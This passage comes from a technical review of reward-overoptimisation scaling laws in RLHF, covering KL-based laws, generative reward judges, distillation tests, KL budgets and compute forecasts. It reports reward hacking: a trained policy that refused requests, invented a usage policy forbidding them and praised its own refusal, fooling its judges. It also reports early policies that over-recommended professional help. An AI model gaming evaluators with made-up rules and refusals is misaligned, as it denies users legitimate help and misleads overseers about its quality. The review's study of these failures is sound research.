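Rafailov and colleagues fitted the reinforcement learning law to these win rates, and its error was half that of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, the shape of the best-of-n law, fitted about as well. Their data therefore favour d over KL as the horizontal axis, but can't distinguish the two laws. The same formula also fitted well when they replaced KL with an estimate of the divergence in the opposite direction.

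*RePO* (2025) presents a training method that has no reference model, and so no KL to measure. It replaces d in the formula with the average margin by which the policy favours preferred responses over rejected ones, and the formula still fits GPT-4 win rates well. A curve with two adjustable coefficients and a single hump can evidently describe many training runs, so a good fit is weak evidence that √KL is the quantity that matters. The advance test by Gao and colleagues is more informative than any of these later fits.

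### Newer judges

Later studies have kept this design but changed the models. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* used a 70B gold model to study the effect of the amount of comparison data, and other recent experiments replace the reward model with a language model that writes out its verdict.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) studied such judges in creative writing. They trained a 32B gold judge on story preferences inferred from Reddit votes and used it to train judges of 0.6B to 14B. They then trained policies on the smaller judges' choices, using a form of DPO that keeps sampling new responses. In one run, between steps 320 and 460, the policy's Elo rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972, while its rating from the gold judge fell from 803 to 501. The two ratings have separate scales, but they moved in opposite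 directions, as in the earlier experiments.

However, this does not confirm the law. The surviving KL values had been smoothed and otherwise processed in ways the researchers could not fully reconstruct, and some were negative. They plotted gold ratings against these values but said the result was not a fitted scaling law, and they set aside their earlier attempts to fit one. Loosening the KL constraint also raised the peak gold rating from 357 to 1,122 over the range they tried, so these runs don't show where a safe limit on KL lies either.

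Gao and colleagues suggested that two reward models with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, and found some weak evidence for this. Raychev and colleagues compared judges that reason before answering with judges that answer directly. The reasoning judges agreed with the gold judge more often on existing stories, but the direct-answer judges produced the policy with the higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. A judge's accuracy on a fixed dataset may therefore be a poor guide to how far a policy can safely optimise against it. However, the gold judge also answered directly, which could have favoured similar judges. A check with a different judge was inconclusive, as policies trained with the direct-answer judges won 42 of 80 comparisons.

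Liu and colleagues found the opposite ranking on general instructions. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model, as the gold judge and to train smaller judges of 1.7B to 14B parameters. Policies trained with judges that answered without reasoning first followed the earlier pattern. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge, while their gold scores rose and then collapsed. Larger judges delayed the collapse and generally raised the peak gold score, as larger proxies had in OpenAI's experiments.

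With reasoning judges, the gold score kept rising throughout training. But one policy trained this way, built on Llama 3.1 8B, had learned to refuse the request, invent a usage policy forbidding it, and add an assessment praising the refusal. It did this consistently across the about 100 examples the researchers inspected. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, the judge in a separate benchmark, where the model scored about 90% against Gemini 2.0 Flash in creative writing.

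Gao and colleagues had cautioned that their laws might break down once policies could manipulate the reward model. Here the manipulation also worked on the gold judge, so the gold curve never turned down, even though the policy had stopped answering people's questions.

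## Using the relationship to predict a training run

Bai and colleagues hoped that the linear relationship they found between reward and √KL would make reinforcement learning more predictable. If policies of different sizes follow parallel lines, researchers can measure the slope on a small policy and use it for a large one, which takes more compute to train. The large policy's predicted reward at a given √KL is then its starting reward plus the slope times √KL.

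### Forecasting a large model from a small one

Suppose a small policy starts with a reward-model score of 0 and reaches 1.5 at d = 5, so its slope is 0.3. If a large policy starts at 1.0, its forecast score with the same slope at d = 8 (64 nats) is 1.0 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.4. This is 2.4 above its start, so the reward model should give a typical new response about a 92% chance of being preferred to a typical old one.

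The small policy would reach the large one's starting score at d = 3.3, or a KL divergence of about 11 nats. Bai and colleagues used the slopes this way to explain how RLHF can improve a model as much as a large increase in size.

The method doesn't predict how far the large policy can go before the relationship stops being linear, and an error in the slope causes a larger error in the forecast as d grows. With a slope of 0.25, the forecast above falls from 3.4 to 3.0. Bai and colleagues offered the idea as a conjecture, and it depends on the lines being parallel.

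Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2B and 6B parameters, training both against the same 12M proxy reward model. The 6B policy gained less gold reward from the start of training to its peak. The gap between proxy and gold rewards was almost the same for both policies, which implies that the 6B policy also gained less proxy reward. Since both peaked at almost the same KL, the 6B policy's average slope of proxy reward against the square root of KL must have been lower up to the peak. A forecast of its proxy reward based on the 1.2B run would have been too high. Results with a 3B proxy were similar.

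The difference was clearest with best-of-n, where the gain at a given n depends on how much the initial policy's responses vary and how well the proxy ranks them. The 6B model's responses may have varied less in quality.

The position of the peak carried over between policy sizes much better than the slope did. The larger policy didn't overoptimize sooner, although Gao and colleagues had thought it might. A small policy might therefore show roughly when to stop training a large one, but two sizes are too few to establish a rule.

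### KL as a clock

Because d grew roughly in proportion to training steps in OpenAI's unpenalised runs, it can serve as a rough measure of how long a run has trained. A run that reaches d = 2 after 100 steps should reach d = 4 after 200. We'd expect this steady growth if successive updates push the policy in a consistent direction. If they pushed it in random directions, d would grow only in proportion to the square root of the number of steps.

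KL divergence grows at different rates in different runs. The 6B policy had a lower KL than the 1.2B policy after the same number of steps, and a KL penalty also slows the growth. The square root of the KL divergence, d, is therefore a better guide than the step count when applying results from one run to another.

### A test on distillation

*Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the most systematic test of the early straight line, though in a related kind of training. In on-policy distillation, a student model learns from a teacher model's feedback on the student's own responses. The teacher scores each token by how much more likely it was than the student to write that token. The study used Qwen2.5 models of five sizes, from 0.5B to 14B, as both students and teachers, which gave 25 pairs. Reinforcement learning on mathematics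 problems had already improved the teachers.

Over the first 30 checkpoints, each student's accuracy on about 6,300 held-out problems was close to linear in d, with R² between 0.932 and 0.988 across the runs. A run counted as leaving the 95% prediction band around its fitted line when accuracy fell below the band for three checkpoints in a row. Nine of the 25 runs did so before training stopped, and other versions of the rule gave between eight and twelve. Later progress followed no common formula. Some students improved more slowly, some levelled off and some got worse.

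The slopes varied widely:

| Student | Slope with the 0.5B teacher | Slope with a teacher of the student's size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 0.573 | 0.573 |
| 1.5B | 0.564 | 0.721 |
| 3B | 0.378 | 0.618 |
| 7B | 0.415 | 0.687 |
| 14B | 0.175 | 0.498 |

A slope of 0.5 means that accuracy rises by 5 percentage points when d increases by 0.1. With the 0.5B teacher, forecasting the largest student's gain from the smallest student's slope would overstate the gain more than threefold. The 14B student learned more slowly, which is unsurprising because it began at about 73% accuracy and its teacher scored only 40%.

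Bao and colleagues also tried to predict the slopes from model sizes and teacher accuracy, but their power law did no better than a simple linear formula. Peak accuracy was easier to predict. A power law fitted without the 14B student predicted that student's peaks with a typical error of about 0.6 percentage points. They also taught a 7B student with a partly trained 3B teacher that was not used in the fit. The power law for peak accuracy predicted 74.1%, and the student reached 73.8%.

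This setting differs from RLHF in that no reward model is trained on human preferences, the feedback arrives token by token, and the vertical axis shows true accuracy instead of proxy reward. The evidence also covers only one model family and one subject, with a single run per pair.

The reinforcement learning runs that produced the teachers are closer to RLHF, and they show that a good early fit can predict later training poorly. Lines fitted to their first four checkpoints had R² of at least 0.991, but had typical errors of 1.6 to 4.1 percentage points when extended to the rest of training, because progress slowed.

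### How much KL the preference data supports

A KL budget limits how far training may move the policy. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias asked how large this budget should be, given the amount of preference data behind the proxy. They proved that

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

where the gain is in gold reward and σ is the standard deviation of that reward across responses. K is the budget in nats, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt.

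When K is the smaller term, this is the ceiling Mroueh proved. The other term comes from the limited data. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. In this model, the comparisons give no information about any other response, so a policy can do no better than choose the best of the relevant ones. If rewards are normally distributed, the reward of the best of N responses is on average at most σ·√(2·ln N) above the mean.

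The team therefore recommends a budget that grows with ln(pM). With 100,000 comparisons and a p of 1%, the data term is 7.6 nats and the gain can't exceed 3.90σ. With 200,000 comparisons, the data term rises only to 8.3 nats and the limit on the gain to 4.07σ. Doubling M always adds less than ln 2, or about 0.7 nats, to the data term, because 1 + 4pM is less than twice 1 + 2pM.

They also showed that the bound isn't far from what is achievable. If annotators compare every pair among about √(2M) responses, they can rank all of them. For large budgets and datasets, selecting from that ranking achieves at least about 71% of the maximum.

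The experiment used a 70B gold reward model to label up to 300,000 pairs of responses, and trained proxies of 0.6B, 1.7B and 4B parameters on datasets of increasing size, starting at 600 comparisons. It then applied best-of-n and exponential tilting to 8,192 responses for each of 128 new prompts, and recorded the highest gold reward each proxy achieved.

With the 0.6B proxy, noiseless labels and best-of-n, a formula linear in √(ln M) fitted these peaks with an R² of 0.992. Formulas linear in √M and M fitted much less well, with R² values of 0.803 and 0.571. A formula linear in ln M reached 0.990, so the results for this proxy give little reason to prefer the predicted √(ln M) to ln M. The evidence for the square root was stronger with the two larger proxies. Under both logarithmic formulas, returns to extra data diminish quickly.

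Using this to set a KL budget for a real run is harder. The test prompts were new, so the proxies must have generalised beyond the responses in their training data. In the theory, p has to account for all of that generalisation, and there is no obvious way to measure p. The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL at which it occurs, and the team didn't train any policies.

The formula seems to need a different scale for reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues had about 140,000 comparisons, which would support a KL budget of at most 12.5 nats even if every response were relevant to every prompt. Reinforcement learning uses KL less efficiently than best-of-n, so stopping at 12.5 nats could give up much of the available improvement. The formula is more useful for estimating how the budget should change with more data than for setting the budget itself.

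It may also fail for small datasets. Gao and colleagues found that proxy reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, and improved steadily only with more.

### Rounds of fresh feedback

Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues extended their reinforcement learning law to this case. If training covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, each round covers d/k. Adding up the gains gives

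R = d(α − β ln d + β ln k)

so k rounds add βd·ln k to the gold reward. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

With the illustrative values used earlier, α = 1 and β = 0.4, a single round peaks at a gold reward of 1.79 when d = 4.48. Covering the same distance in four rounds would add 2.48, for a total of 4.28. But the formula can't hold for many short rounds, because the underlying law fails near the starting point. With 13 or more rounds, the predicted reward exceeds √2·d, the ceiling that applies when gold reward is normally distributed.

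The assumption about distance is also doubtful. Distances add up if each round pushes the policy in the same direction, but a new reward model may push it in a different one. Gao and colleagues left testing both assumptions to future work.

Bai and colleagues had already found that fresh feedback helps. They trained two 52B policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One dataset came from early models, while the other included responses from models improved by best-of-n or RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the second dataset. This result doesn't test the ln k formula because Bai and colleagues trained a new policy in each round instead of continuing to train the old one.

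### Measuring KL consistently

A slope from one run can help predict another only if KL is measured the same way in both. Bao and colleagues averaged KL over tokens, while Gao and colleagues used the total for the whole response. The distillation runs typically stayed on their lines until d was about 0.3, or 0.09 nats per token. For a 500-token response, that is about 45 nats in total, or a d of 6.7. Response length can also change during training, and if it doubles while KL per token stays the same, d for the whole response rises by 41%.

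The choice of KL estimator matters too, because the basic one, the mean log-ratio, can be negative, which leaves d undefined. A popular alternative adds π₀(y)/π(y) − 1 to each log-ratio. This extra term averages zero in theory and makes every estimate non-negative, but it becomes very large if the trained policy produces a response that the initial policy was far more likely to produce.

Amini and colleagues compared these methods on a GPT-2 model they had trained to write positive film reviews. With one response per prompt, the basic estimator gave a KL of 6.76 nats with a standard deviation of 0.16. The non-negative estimator gave 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54, and numerical problems made it too low on average. Its estimates within one standard deviation of 6.28 correspond to values of d from 1.9 to 3.0. Their own estimator, which computes the KL at each token exactly, gave 6.76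 with a standard deviation of 0.11.

Bao and colleagues applied the non-negative formula to each token, where the ratios should be less extreme, but they did not check whether another estimator would change their results.

In runs with a KL penalty, the choice of KL estimator can affect the training as well as the plot. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that an unbiased estimate of KL can push the policy in the wrong direction on average, depending on how the training code uses it. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with the basic estimator and 18 with their own. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% used their estimator. Two runs with the same nominal penalty can therefore follow different curves.

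Changing the reward model also invalidates the old slope. The new model may spread its scores more widely or favour different responses, so the same policy could have a different slope under it. Each round that retrains the reward model on fresh feedback therefore needs a new forecast.

### New skills and unexpected behaviour

Selection alone can bend the curve, as the earlier pass/fail examples showed, so a departure from the straight line does not by itself show that RLHF has started to teach a model new skills. Bai and colleagues had suggested that it might mark that point.

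Telling new skills from existing ones is hard even when looking at a model's responses. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared Qwen3-14B-Base with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They drew 16 responses from each model to each of 240 questions and used a language model to help group the responses by strategy. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 on average, against 3.24 for the base model), but 12.7% of its responses used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 responses to the same question.

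In one coding problem, for example, all 16 of the base model's responses compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's 16 responses used a binary search. The base model may already have had this skill, because 16 samples can easily miss a rare approach. If it used binary search 2% of the time, there would be a 72% chance of seeing none in 16 responses. Raising the frequency from 2% to 11 in 16 takes only about 2.1 nats of KL divergence.

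Cheng and colleagues also proved, in a simplified model, that reweighting existing strategies can increase the share of problems a model solves at least once in many attempts. In one planning task, the share solved within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51% after training. Such a gain therefore doesn't prove that the model learned a new strategy. None of these results tests the proposal directly, because they compare sampled responses instead of reward curves.

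Bai and colleagues also hoped that more predictable training would help detect unexpected behaviour. A prediction band like the one in the distillation study could flag a checkpoint for inspection, but it wouldn't identify the cause. It could also miss the most important failures. In OpenAI's experiments, for example, a plot of proxy reward would not have revealed the fall in gold reward.

Anthropic's team had a similar problem. Many of its early policies recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any distress. The team concluded that it had trained too hard for harmlessness and not hard enough for helpfulness. Plotting the scores for helpfulness and harmlessness prompts separately showed the imbalance, which a single average could have hidden.

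### Compute as the axis

Recent studies of reinforcement learning for reasoning mostly predict progress from computing power, not KL. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, modelled the share of problems solved, R, as an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute, C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the pass rate at which progress stops. C_mid is the compute needed for half the total gain, and B controls how steep the curve is. A fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of an 8B model's training, excluding the earliest part, closely predicted the pass rate over the next 50,000.

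Compute has a practical advantage over d because developers can choose it in advance, while they learn d only as the run proceeds. Many of these training methods, including the one Khatri and colleagues started from, also have no KL penalty, so they don't need to track distance from an initial policy.

*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) covers runs too short to show where progress stops, so it measures the gain from each tenfold increase in compute. It also offers pretraining loss as an alternative to the starting score in the forecast by Bai and colleagues. At a given amount of reinforcement learning compute, models with lower pretraining loss performed better, with correlations between −0.93 and −0.99.

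A slope against d can't simply be converted into one of these compute laws. If d grows in proportion to steps and every step uses the same compute, a gain that is linear in d doubles when compute doubles, whereas a gain that is linear in the logarithm of compute grows by the same amount with each doubling.

Forecasts based on compute also have limits. Cheng and colleagues fitted an S-shaped curve and a straight line in log compute to the first 200 steps of training, then continued training to step 350. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable up to step 200. After that, a model trained on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while one trained on mathematics and code levelled off. Predictions were more reliable for mathematics than for coding or planning.
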